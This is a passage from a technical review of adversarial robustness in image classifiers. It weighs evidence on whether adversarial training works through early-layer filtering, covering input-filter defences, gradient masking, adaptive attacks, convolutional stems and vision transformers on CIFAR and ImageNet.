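| Network and dataset | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.3% → 83.1% | 27.0% → 60.0% | 12.4% → 55.1% |
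| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 92.4% → 80.4% | 54.9% → 63.1% | 43.8% → 60.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-10 | 92.3% → 87.1% | 52.2% → 66.2% | 42.2% → 62.3% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 65.3% → 54.9% | 3.8% → 26.4% | 1.0% → 21.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 77.9% → 62.2% | 20.7% → 44.4% | 10.9% → 41.1% |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 69.7% → 61.0% | 31.8% → 35.2% | 24.1% → 28.1% |

On the CIFAR datasets, the filter raised accuracy under AutoAttack by between 17 and 43 percentage points. On TinyImageNet it raised it by only four points and lowered clean accuracy by nearly nine. The filter doesn't reliably help against random noise either. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 16/255, it raised the accuracy of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 from 73.3% to 78.4% but lowered that of VGG-16 from 75.1% to 67.1%.

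Suresh and colleagues also compare their ResNet-20 with an adversarially trained one from a 2023 paper by Lukasik and colleagues. That network had 70.3% clean accuracy, 46.3% under PGD and 36.5% under AutoAttack, and the network with the filter scored higher on all three. But the adversarially trained network is a weak baseline. It was trained against a single-step attack with a budget of 8/255, and it lost 24 points under PGD at only 1/255. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues lost 41 points at 8/255.

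The picture changes with the size of the attack. In the supplement to their 2024 preprint, Suresh and colleagues raised the budget for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 in steps:

| Budget | PGD, no filter | PGD, with filter | AutoAttack, no filter | AutoAttack, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 26.3% | 60.2% | 11.4% | 55.2% |
| 2/255 | 3.6% | 36.8% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
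| 8/255 | – | 0.9% | – | 0.0% |

The network with the filter has no defence against attacks at the usual budget of 8/255. Bakiskan's adversarially trained ResNet kept 48.4% accuracy under PGD at that budget, though it is a much larger network. With the filter, an attacker does need between two and four times the budget to reduce accuracy to the ordinary network's 11.4%, as one would expect if the first layer amplifies perturbations less.

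The attacks also adapted to the filter. At a budget of 4/255, PGD perturbations against the ordinary network had strong high-frequency components, whereas those against the filtered network were concentrated at very low frequencies. The filter suppresses fine detail, so PGD found coarse perturbations that pass through it. Yin and colleagues saw the same shift after adversarial training, but the filtered network had never trained on perturbed images.

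Suresh and colleagues report that the filter alone gives no robustness on ImageNet, so they combined it with single-step adversarial training at 4/255. The resulting ResNet-50 scored 53.0% under AutoAttack. Lukasik and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 24.3%, and a baseline without the filter scored 1.1%.

These comparisons are hard to trust. The conference paper describes the baseline as adversarially trained, but the preprint calls it only "Baseline". If it was adversarially trained, its 42.4% under a single-step attack and 1.1% under AutoAttack suggest that the training failed. The test budget is also uncertain. The paper's default is 1/255, and 53.0% would be implausibly high at 4/255, where the ImageNet models in Gavrikov and Keuper's study averaged 30.8%. If Lukasik's group tested at a larger budget, the two adversarially trained networks were tested against different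 attacks.

Even a filter that worked at 8/255 would show only that filtering can make a network robust, not that adversarial training works by filtering. Adversarial training changes only the weights, and a 3 × 3 first convolution can't average over a 15 × 15 patch, whatever its weights are. Bakiskan's ResNet was almost as robust with a standard first convolution, so any filtering in that network must have happened in later layers. Conversely, the failure of one filter trained on clean images doesn't rule out a better one.

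### Why earlier input filters failed

Before Suresh's work, researchers had proposed many filters that clean up a picture before it enters the classifier. Most looked robust only because they had been tested against weak attacks.

A common cause is gradient masking, where harmful perturbations exist but an attack fails to find them because its gradients are uninformative. For example, a filter that rounds pixel values has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. A change of 8/255 can still push many pixels to the next level.

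Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a simple way around this. If g is the filter and f is the classifier, the attack applies the filter as usual when it computes the network's output. When it computes the gradient, it treats the filter as if it returned the picture unchanged:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

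The approximation works because a filter that keeps the picture recognisable must return an image close to its input. Each step of the attack is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. For filters that make random choices, such as cropping at a random position, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws.

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from one machine learning conference, all said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on uninformative gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one in part.

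Several of the defeated defences were input filters. One group had proposed JPEG compression, coarser colour levels, total variation smoothing, and rebuilding the picture from patches of clean images. The best of these had kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet, but the new attack reduced that to zero. PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace the picture with a similar but more probable one. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a claimed 46% to 9%.

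Another defence, thermometer encoding, resembles the thresholds that Mądry and colleagues found in their MNIST networks. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros recording which cut-offs the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, and 80% when they combined it with adversarial training. Athalye's group reduced these figures to 0% and 30% with a better attack. Adversarial training alone gives about 50%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. The network had been trained only against an attack that the encoding could disrupt, so it never learned to resist a better one.

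Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy that Mądry's group had claimed for adversarial training, and they found no sign of gradient masking.

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some test against such attacks, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Many defenders had reused an attack that broke an older defence without adjusting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no fixed procedure can replace an attack tailored to the defence.

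One of the thirteen defences was a filter for MNIST that kept only the strongest frequency components of each image, to resist attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. Its designers had computed perturbations against the unfiltered classifier and shown that the filter removed them. Tramèr's group attacked the filter and classifier together, which was straightforward because the filter was already differentiable. Their attack changed a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 needed for a classifier with no defence.

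### Attacks on the built-in filter

Suresh's first layer avoids the most basic of these errors because convolution and max-pooling both have usable gradients, so PGD and AutoAttack can compute gradients through the layer. The gradient-free part of AutoAttack provides a further check.

In four of the five CIFAR networks with the filter, the single-step attack left accuracy 0.4 to 1.3 points lower than 40-step PGD did. This is a mild warning sign, because repeated small steps should do more damage than a single large one, and Athalye and colleagues list the reverse as a symptom of gradient masking. At larger budgets, however, PGD was far stronger than the single-step attack (0.9% accuracy against 12.4% at 8/255), and AutoAttack reduced accuracy to zero. These low accuracies are good evidence that gradient masking accounts for little of the filter's apparent robustness.

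Suresh and colleagues report no attack tailored to their filter. A max-pool passes gradient only to the largest value in each window, so the gradient carries no information about which other values could become the largest. An attack might be stronger if it replaced the max-pool with an average when computing the gradient, or if it started PGD from smooth, coarse perturbations. Either change could lower the 55.1% at 1/255, though it's hard to guess by how much.

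### Regularising one layer or three

Instead of changing the shape of the first layer, a designer can change what training rewards there. Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, added a penalty to the training loss of a small CIFAR-10 network. Let Fᵢ be the activation of layer i and ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. The penalty depends on the angle between them:

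$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \sum_i \beta_i\left(1 - \frac{\nabla_{F_i}L\cdot F_i}{\|\nabla_{F_i}L\|_2\,\|F_i\|_2}\right)$$

where βᵢ sets the strength of the penalty at layer i. It vanishes when the gradient points in the same direction as the activation. A small change at right angles to the activation then leaves the loss unchanged, to a first approximation. Lin and colleagues argue that these are the dangerous changes, since a change along the activation mostly strengthens or weakens features that are already there.

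The penalty is weak because it controls the gradient's direction but not its size. An ℓ∞ attacker isn't limited to perturbations at right angles and can increase the loss, to first order, by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the pixel gradient's entries, whichever way the gradient points.

Lin and colleagues applied the penalty either to the first convolution alone or to the first three layers, and trained each kind of network five times. They tested the networks only on pictures that all of them classified correctly without an attack. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and targeted APGD changes the picture to push the network toward particular wrong labels.

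| Attack | Standard training | Adversarial training | Penalty on first convolution | Penalty on first three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.3% | 24.6% | 73.2% | 74.6% |
| APGD | 0.1% | 42.5% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| Targeted APGD | 0.0% | 28.0% | 21.5% | 19.4% |
| Square Attack | 8.1% | 27.9% | 54.3% | 57.3% |
| AutoAttack | 86.3% | 87.5% | 86.4% | 86.5% |

On these figures, penalising two more layers adds one to three points under most attacks and subtracts two under targeted APGD. The differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. Lin and colleagues infer that the first layer matters most and that deeper layers add a little.

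The penalty applies to the gradient at the first convolution's output, which is computed backwards through every later layer. Training can therefore satisfy the penalty by changing weights anywhere in the network, so the penalty doesn't build a filter into the first layer. The alignment was also much weaker on the test images, with an average cosine of 0.47, compared with 0.94 on the training images.

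The table of robustness results gives no perturbation budgets, and its AutoAttack row can't be comparable to the rest. AutoAttack includes versions of APGD, so at the same budget it can't leave a standard network with 86.3% accuracy when APGD alone leaves it with 0.1%. The network with the first-layer penalty is 49 points more accurate than the adversarially trained one under PGD, but more than six points less accurate under targeted APGD. Gradient masking would explain why the lead disappears under the stronger attack.

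Lin's group ran many more attacks than these, but most were closely related to PGD. Tramèr and colleagues warn that when one such attack fails, the others probably will too, so running many of them adds little.

### Filters in the middle of the network

Xie and colleagues placed their filters deeper, and kept adversarial training. They added four denoising blocks to a ResNet-152 for ImageNet, one after each of the four main stages. The best version uses non-local means, which replaces the features at each position with a weighted average over all positions in the picture:

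$$y_i = \frac{1}{C}\sum_j f(x_i,x_j)\,x_j$$

Here xⱼ is the vector of features at position j, f gives more weight to positions whose features resemble those at position i, and C scales the result. Averaging an isolated false activation with the rest of a plain background shrinks it. A 1 × 1 convolution then processes the average, and a residual connection adds back the original features.

Xie's group trained the whole network against 30-step PGD with a budget of 16 on the 256-step pixel scale, four times the usual ImageNet budget. The attacks tried to force a randomly chosen label, which is harder for the attacker than causing any error at all, so the results aren't comparable with those of untargeted attacks. In 2018, these were the accuracies under white-box PGD:

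| Network, adversarially trained | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with denoising blocks | 55.7% | 45.5% | 42.6% |

The blocks raised accuracy under attack by three to four percentage points at every attack length. Clean accuracy also rose, from 62.3% to 65.3%. Extra capacity alone doesn't explain the gain, because blocks of the same design without the averaging step helped less. Even a plain 3 × 3 average gave some benefit.

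Xie and colleagues found that filtering was useful only in combination with other components. When they removed the 1 × 1 convolution from the blocks, accuracy under 100-step PGD fell to 36.8%, below that of the network with no blocks. Without the residual connection, the network failed to train. Averaging removes useful signal along with noise, so the network needs some way to weigh the filtered features against the original ones.

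In the same paper, Xie's group tested the denoiser of Liao and colleagues, which had won a 2017 competition. They attacked it with five of that competition's strongest attacks, none of which had access to the network's weights, and counted a picture as correct only if the network withstood all five. Liao's denoiser scored 0.04%. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 scored 43.1% without a filter and 46.4% with the four denoising blocks.

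## Whether the effect holds across architectures and datasets

Most of the evidence on early layers comes from CIFAR-10 networks that begin with 3 × 3 filters. The table lists where researchers have tested each claim and what they left out.

| Claim | Dataset | Networks | Norm and budget | Studies | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholding | MNIST | Small networks with two convolutions | ℓ∞, 0.3 | Mądry and colleagues; Maini and colleagues | Nearly black-and-white pictures |
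| Thresholding | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | RobustBench models; activation maps from one WideResNet | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Gavrikov and Keuper | No count of units that the attack cannot activate |
| Thresholding | ImageNet | None | – | – | First layers untested |
| Smoothing | ImageNet | AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ2, 3 | Chen and colleagues | Only random noise, tracked only in AlexNet |
| Smoothing | CIFAR-10 | A ResNet with filters smoothed after training | ℓ∞, 0.03 | Wang and colleagues | No attack stronger than PGD |
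| Slower growth | CIFAR-10 | One ResNet, one VGG | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Bakiskan and colleagues | One training run each, no noise baseline |
| Slower growth | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 4/255 | Siddiqui and Breuel | Plots of activations, no ratios |
| Need for robust early layers | CIFAR-10 | Several ResNets and VGGs | Mostly ℓ∞, 8/255 | Bakiskan and colleagues; Siddiqui and Breuel; Gowda and colleagues | Results depend on the order of training |
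| Need for robust early layers | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 4/255 | Siddiqui and Breuel | One architecture, single-step training |

The rows on thresholding and smoothing are hard to compare because dataset, filter size and attack norm all change together. The smooth filters come from ImageNet networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, and the centre-weighted ones come from CIFAR networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks. On MNIST, the norm alone determined whether Maini's networks learned one-weight filters, so it might also explain the difference between the CIFAR and ImageNet filters.

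### First layers of ImageNet networks

*EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for training and testing robust ImageNet models, and plots the 7 × 7 first-layer filters of a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The standard filters pick out edges, colours and other fine detail, which the paper describes as "largely suppressed" in the adversarially trained network. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) lists other models from the toolkit among those trained for ℓ∞ robustness, so this ResNet-50 probably was too. If so, smooth filters don't require training against ℓ2 attacks, and filter size and dataset are likelier reasons for the contrast with CIFAR-10 than the type of attack.

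This is a visual impression from one pair of networks, without measuring smoothness or passing perturbations through the filters. Mao and colleagues infer that robust models focus more on image structure and object shape. That may be true of the whole network, but a 7 × 7 filter spans 3% of the width of a 224-pixel image, so it can't respond to the shape of most objects.

A wide filter can nevertheless remove patterns that a 3 × 3 filter can't. If a filter averages k neighbouring pixels with equal weights, it keeps this share of the amplitude of a wave with frequency f:

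$$A_k(f) = \left|\frac{\sin(\pi k f)}{k\,\sin(\pi f)}\right|$$

| Width of the average | Wave repeats every 4 pixels | Every 8 pixels | Every 16 pixels | Every 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | 33% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| 7 pixels | 14% | 14% | 72% | 92% |
| 11 pixels | 9% | 22% | 39% | 82% |

The table assumes equal weights, which real filters don't have, so it shows what their width makes possible rather than what they do. Even the 11-pixel average lets through most of a wave that repeats every 32 pixels.

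A CIFAR network can do the same averaging over several layers. Three stacked 3 × 3 convolutions at stride 1 cover 7 × 7 pixels, and five cover 11 × 11. The first convolution of an ImageNet ResNet may therefore correspond to most of the first stage of a CIFAR network, so comparing only the first convolutions could miss smoothing that the CIFAR network does a few layers later.

The first layer's stride also matters. AlexNet's first layer moves its filters four pixels at a time, so if a perturbation repeats every four pixels, each filter position covers the same part of the pattern. Any of the perturbation that the filters don't remove then reaches the next layer as a constant shift. Later layers can't smooth this shift away because it is no longer fine detail. With a stride of 1, the pattern would still alternate, and a later layer could average it out.

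A strided first layer has to remove fine patterns itself, or they can be aliased into coarser ones. This might be why adversarial training smooths the first layer of AlexNet and ResNet-50 but not of CIFAR networks. The *EasyRobust* models include an adversarially trained VGG-16, which could be used to test this because VGG networks begin with 3 × 3 filters at stride 1 even on ImageNet. If its first-layer filters are centre-weighted, the design of the first layer explains the difference better than the dataset does.

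Wide first-layer filters don't seem necessary for the level of robustness these models reach. In the toolkit's tests under AutoAttack at 4/255, ResNet-50 scored 34.9% and EfficientNet-B0 scored 35.1%. EfficientNet-B0 begins with 3 × 3 filters at stride 2 and has about a fifth as many weights as ResNet-50. VGG-16 scored 25.9%. The three networks differ in many other ways, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the first layer.

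### Noise directions in robust ImageNet networks

For growth through the layers, the closest ImageNet evidence is in *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames*, which tested ResNet-50s trained with different ℓ2 budgets. The experiment took a set of small random-noise vectors at one picture and computed what each became at successive layers. It then measured how evenly the resulting vectors spread over different directions, using the stable rank:

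$$r = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of the matrix whose columns are those vectors, and σ₁ is the largest. If the vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other, r equals the number of vectors. If one direction dominates, r is close to 1.

In a standard ResNet-50, the stable rank of the noise vectors fell quickly with depth. Adversarial training with a larger perturbation budget generally kept this rank higher, while slightly lowering the stable rank for small natural changes such as shifts in hue or brightness. The paper concludes that adversarial training makes a network preserve noise directions better and meaningful ones less well, which sounds like the opposite of noise removal.

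But the stable rank doesn't depend on the overall size of the noise, so it can rise while the noise shrinks. Suppose a layer stretches one of 19 noise directions sixfold and halves the other 18. The stable rank is then (36 + 18 × 0.25)/36, or about 1.1. If adversarial training reduces the sixfold stretch to a factor of one and changes nothing else, the stable rank rises to 5.5, although the layer passes on much less noise in total. The result is therefore compatible with lower amplification. Determining whether the noise shrinks would also require the lengths of the vectors relative to the signal.

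### Similar representations in different architectures

If adversarial training led every architecture to the same internal solution, findings from a few ResNets would probably apply to other networks. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*. They argued that ordinary comparisons overestimate the similarity between networks because features occur together in photographs. One network might recognise dogs by their ears and another by their fur, but both would respond to the same pictures because most dogs have both features.

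To separate such features, they used image inversion. It starts from a picture s of a different class and changes it by gradient descent until its activation h(s) in the first network is close to that of the target picture x:

$$\min_{s}\; \frac{\|h(s)-h(x)\|_2}{\|h(x)\|_2}$$

The inverted picture should contain the features that the first network uses and few others. If the first network uses only ears, the inverted picture may have ears but no fur. A second network that relies on fur will then respond differently to the inverted picture than to the target.

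Measured this way, different architectures were much less alike than earlier work had suggested, but they became more alike as they became more robust. In the blog post *a better index of similarity*, Jones adds that making one architecture more robust also made it more similar to every other architecture, regardless of how robust the others were.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich re-examined the claim in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025). They compared seven convolutional networks on ImageNet, with ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 3, and smaller sets of budgets or networks on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On full ImageNet, similarity rose with robustness under all four measures. Only a measure based on nearest neighbours showed a significant trend on the other two datasets with ordinary images. With inverted images, the trend appeared on all three datasets.

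The CIFAR-10 networks may have differed too much in accuracy for a fair test. At the largest budget for each dataset, clean accuracy ranged from 57% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 53% to 70% on ImageNet. Networks that have learned the task to such different degrees are unlikely to have similar activations, whatever adversarial training does.

As the ImageNet networks became more robust, they agreed less often on the labels of clean images, even though their activations just before the final layer became more alike. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced the final layers with new ones trained on clean images, agreement rose above the level of the original networks, so the disagreement comes at least partly from the final layers.

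None of this shows that robust networks share a filtering mechanism. The re-examination compared only activations just before the final layer, and each network could have handled a perturbation differently in earlier layers. Of the seven architectures, VGG-16 begins with 3 × 3 filters and the other six begin with 7 × 7 filters at stride 2, so any similarity between its final activations and theirs must arise from different first layers.

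*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* measures whether two networks ignore the same changes to a picture. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained ResNets and VGGs shared many of these invariances just before the final layer, despite their different designs. The paper also compared, layer by layer, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on CIFAR-100. The early layers shared the most invariances, and adversarial training substantially increased the sharing at every layer.

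We would expect sharing at the early layers if both networks had learned a similar filter, but the early layers of two networks trained on photographs tend to be alike anyway. The increase in sharing at every later layer suggests a change throughout the network. The measure also doesn't identify which input changes both networks ignore, so these may not include adversarial perturbations.

Jones's inversion results fit the account based on different features at least as well as the one based on early-layer filtering. Many fragile features may predict the label, while far fewer features remain predictive under attack. Networks restricted to the latter would have fewer features to use and so would become more alike, whether or not their early layers filtered anything.

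### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has a patch embedding and attention layers instead of convolutional stages. It cuts the picture into square patches, usually 16 × 16 pixels, and the patch embedding turns each patch into a vector, called a token, by taking weighted sums of its pixel values. With patches of that size, a 224 × 224 picture gives 196 tokens. In each attention layer, every token takes in information from the others in proportion to relevance weights that the network computes, so even the first attention layer can combine information from opposite corners of the picture.

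A patch embedding is a convolution with 16 × 16 filters at stride 16. It could smooth each patch, but it can't act as a threshold because no ReLU follows it. In ViT-B, a common medium-sized design, it doesn't have to discard anything, since each patch has 768 colour values and its token has 768 numbers. In the smaller ViT-S, a token has only 384 numbers, so the embedding must discard half of the dimensions.

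Standard transformers also seem to be vulnerable to different perturbations. According to *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, the errors of standard convolutional networks come from the middle and high frequencies of adversarial examples. When those frequencies were removed, the networks were about equally accurate on clean and attacked images.

Given only the low frequencies, three standard transformers were 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones. The same pattern held on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and under four kinds of attack. A smoothing first layer should therefore protect a transformer less than a convolutional network, because it would let more of the attack through. But the paper covers adversarial training only for convolutional networks, so it doesn't show what adversarial training changes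 in a transformer.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of a ViT-B fine-tuned on 10,000 ImageNet images with Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. Despite the title, the study used no adversarial attacks, so the network is not adversarially trained in the usual sense.

Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%. It hardly affected accuracy on noisy pictures, and training on noise hardly helped with blur. To find where the gain arose, the researchers applied the network's final classifier to the activations of every layer. The probability of the correct class was about the same for all the networks at the first layers, but in the middle to late layers it became higher for those trained on the strongest distortion.

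This does not rule out early filtering in transformers, because the method could easily miss an early change. The final classifier operates on late activations and extracts almost no useful information from early ones in any of the networks. A cleaner signal in the second layer might therefore show up only in the eighth, after the network has converted it into a form the classifier can use.

Gao and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the second-to-last layer. For each picture, they compared the autoencoder's features with and without the distortion. The similarities had nearly the same distribution before and after fine-tuning. They infer that the gain in accuracy doesn't depend on fundamentally different features. But the fine-tuning was short and used few pictures, so large changes were unlikely. Full adversarial training might change the features far more.

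When Singh and colleagues gave convolutional networks and transformers the same long training, ConvNeXt-T, a modernised ResNet, had 48.6% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 44.0% for the similarly sized ViT-S. Transformers take the top five places in the *EasyRobust* ranking of adversarially trained ImageNet models, but this does not show that convolutional early layers are a disadvantage, because the two families were trained with different optimisers and data augmentation.

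### Replacing the patch embedding with convolutions

Singh and colleagues also changed the first layers of these networks. They replaced ConvNeXt's usual patch stem, which divides the image into 4 × 4 patches that don't overlap, with a convolutional stem of two 3 × 3 layers at stride 2, each followed by normalisation and a GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. In the small transformer and in an isotropic ConvNeXt, which keeps one resolution throughout like a transformer, they replaced the 16 × 16 patches with four such layers. The change increases the number of weights in ConvNeXt-T by only 0.1%.

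They trained all the networks against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255, then tested them under AutoAttack with that budget, an ℓ2 budget of 2, and an ℓ1 budget of 75. Each cell shows robust accuracy with the patch stem, then with the convolutional stem. The first three networks had 300 epochs of adversarial training, and the two larger ones had 50.

| Network | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6% → 49.5% | 38.0% → 48.4% | 14.9% → 24.5% |
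| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 44.2% → 45.9% | 36.6% → 49.2% | 14.9% → 27.9% |
| ViT-S | 44.0% → 48.1% | 37.5% → 50.4% | 15.1% → 26.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.3% → 54.4% | 48.5% → 50.1% | 23.7% → 24.8% |
| ViT-B | 50.0% → 52.6% | 52.1% → 54.4% | 33.1% → 31.2% |

In the small networks, the convolutional stem helped only modestly against the kind of attack used in training, but greatly against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. Pre-training can't explain these larger gains, because they also appeared in networks that started adversarial training from random weights. The gains were much smaller in the large networks, and ViT-B's accuracy against ℓ1 attacks fell.

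The group adversarially trained ConvNeXt-T for 50 epochs with each of several other stems. The second column gives the area of the image that one stem output depends on.

| Stem | Area covered, in pixels | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, stride 4 | 4 × 4 | 46.5% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
| 7 × 7, stride 4 | 7 × 7 | 46.6% | 38.4% | 17.6% |
| 7 × 7, stride 2, then 3 × 3, stride 2 | 11 × 11 | 47.6% | 38.8% | 18.7% |
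| 5 × 5, stride 2, then 3 × 3, stride 2 | 9 × 9 | 47.4% | 44.2% | 21.2% |
| 3 × 3, stride 2, twice | 7 × 7 | 46.2% | 47.8% | 27.7% |

A single 7 × 7 layer and two 3 × 3 layers cover the same area, but the stem with two 3 × 3 layers is nine points better under ℓ2 attacks and ten points better under ℓ1 attacks. Averaging over many pixels is therefore probably not the main way the first layers protect the network. Some of the differences come from initialisation, since all the stems except the first started from random weights in this comparison. When the group gave the last two stems the same standard pre-training, their results were almost identical.

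Robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks varied by less than 1.5 points across the five stems. This agrees with Bakiskan's finding on CIFAR-10 that the rest of the network can compensate for a first convolution that was not adversarially trained. The later layers apparently adapt to whatever the stem outputs when the attack is the one used in training. The stem matters more under attacks the network was not trained on.

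Singh and colleagues don't explain why the stem matters against ℓ2 attacks, but the perturbation budgets suggest a possible reason. A full ℓ∞ perturbation of 4/255 on a 224 × 224 colour image has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, three times the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 attack can therefore succeed where the ℓ∞ attack fails only by concentrating its change, moving some values by more than 4/255. A two-layer stem might filter such changes early. The first normalisation would limit how far a few strongly altered pixels can push an activation, and the second layer would then mix the affected positions with unaffected neighbours. This is only a guess, and nobody seems to have measured the perturbation after either kind of stem.

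### Why the effect looks weaker or later on ImageNet

Adversarial training changed the 3 × 3 filters of CIFAR-10 models most, those of CIFAR-100 models less, and those of ImageNet models hardly at all. The difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 might be due to the number of classes, or to the lower robust accuracy that comes with more classes. It can't be due to image size or perturbation budget, which were the same for both datasets.

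Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the same network, a small ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem, at a budget of 8/255 on each of the three datasets. Its robust accuracy was 56.0% on CIFAR-10, 32.3% on CIFAR-100 and 29.6% on ImageNet. Most of the drop occurs between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes but pictures of the same size, while ImageNet's pictures are larger. The difficulty of the classification task is therefore a more likely cause of low robust accuracy than picture size, although ImageNet also has many more training pictures, which could offset some of the difficulty.

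When the group tested their largest ConvNeXt, trained at 224 pixels, on larger images, its robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 56.1% to 57.3% at 256 pixels and was still 56.6% at 320. Larger images give an ℓ∞ attacker more values to change, but the benefit of more detail outweighed the stronger attack. At 8/255, accuracy rose slightly at 256 pixels but fell from 30.4% to 27.9% at 320, so this balance depends on the perturbation budget.

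The important layers lie deeper on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and image size is a better explanation for this than the number of classes. Siddiqui and Breuel saw the same shift on Imagenette, which has larger images than CIFAR-10 but the same number of classes.

One explanation Gavrikov and Keuper give for the small change in ImageNet filters is the smaller perturbation budget, which is harder to rule out. Singh's group trained several networks at 4/255 and then fine-tuned them at 8/255. Comparing the stem filters before and after fine-tuning would show whether the larger budget makes them smoother or more centre-weighted, though 25 epochs may be too few for the filters to change much.

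Using fewer attack steps in training seems to make little difference, at least to accuracy. A ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem scored 46.4% after single-step training and 47.5% after two-step training. The rest of the training recipe matters much more. With the ordinary patch stem, the same architecture improved from 37.1% to 48.6% when training started from a standard pre-trained network, used heavier data augmentation and ran for longer.

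Gavrikov and Keuper also offered the limited robustness of the ImageNet models they studied as an explanation, and the newer networks make this easier to test. These networks reach up to 56.3% robust accuracy at 4/255, and their convolutional stems have 3 × 3 filters like those of CIFAR networks. Measuring how much these filters differ from those in the standard versions would separate the effect of low robust accuracy from that of the dataset, without the change in filter size that complicates the older comparisons.
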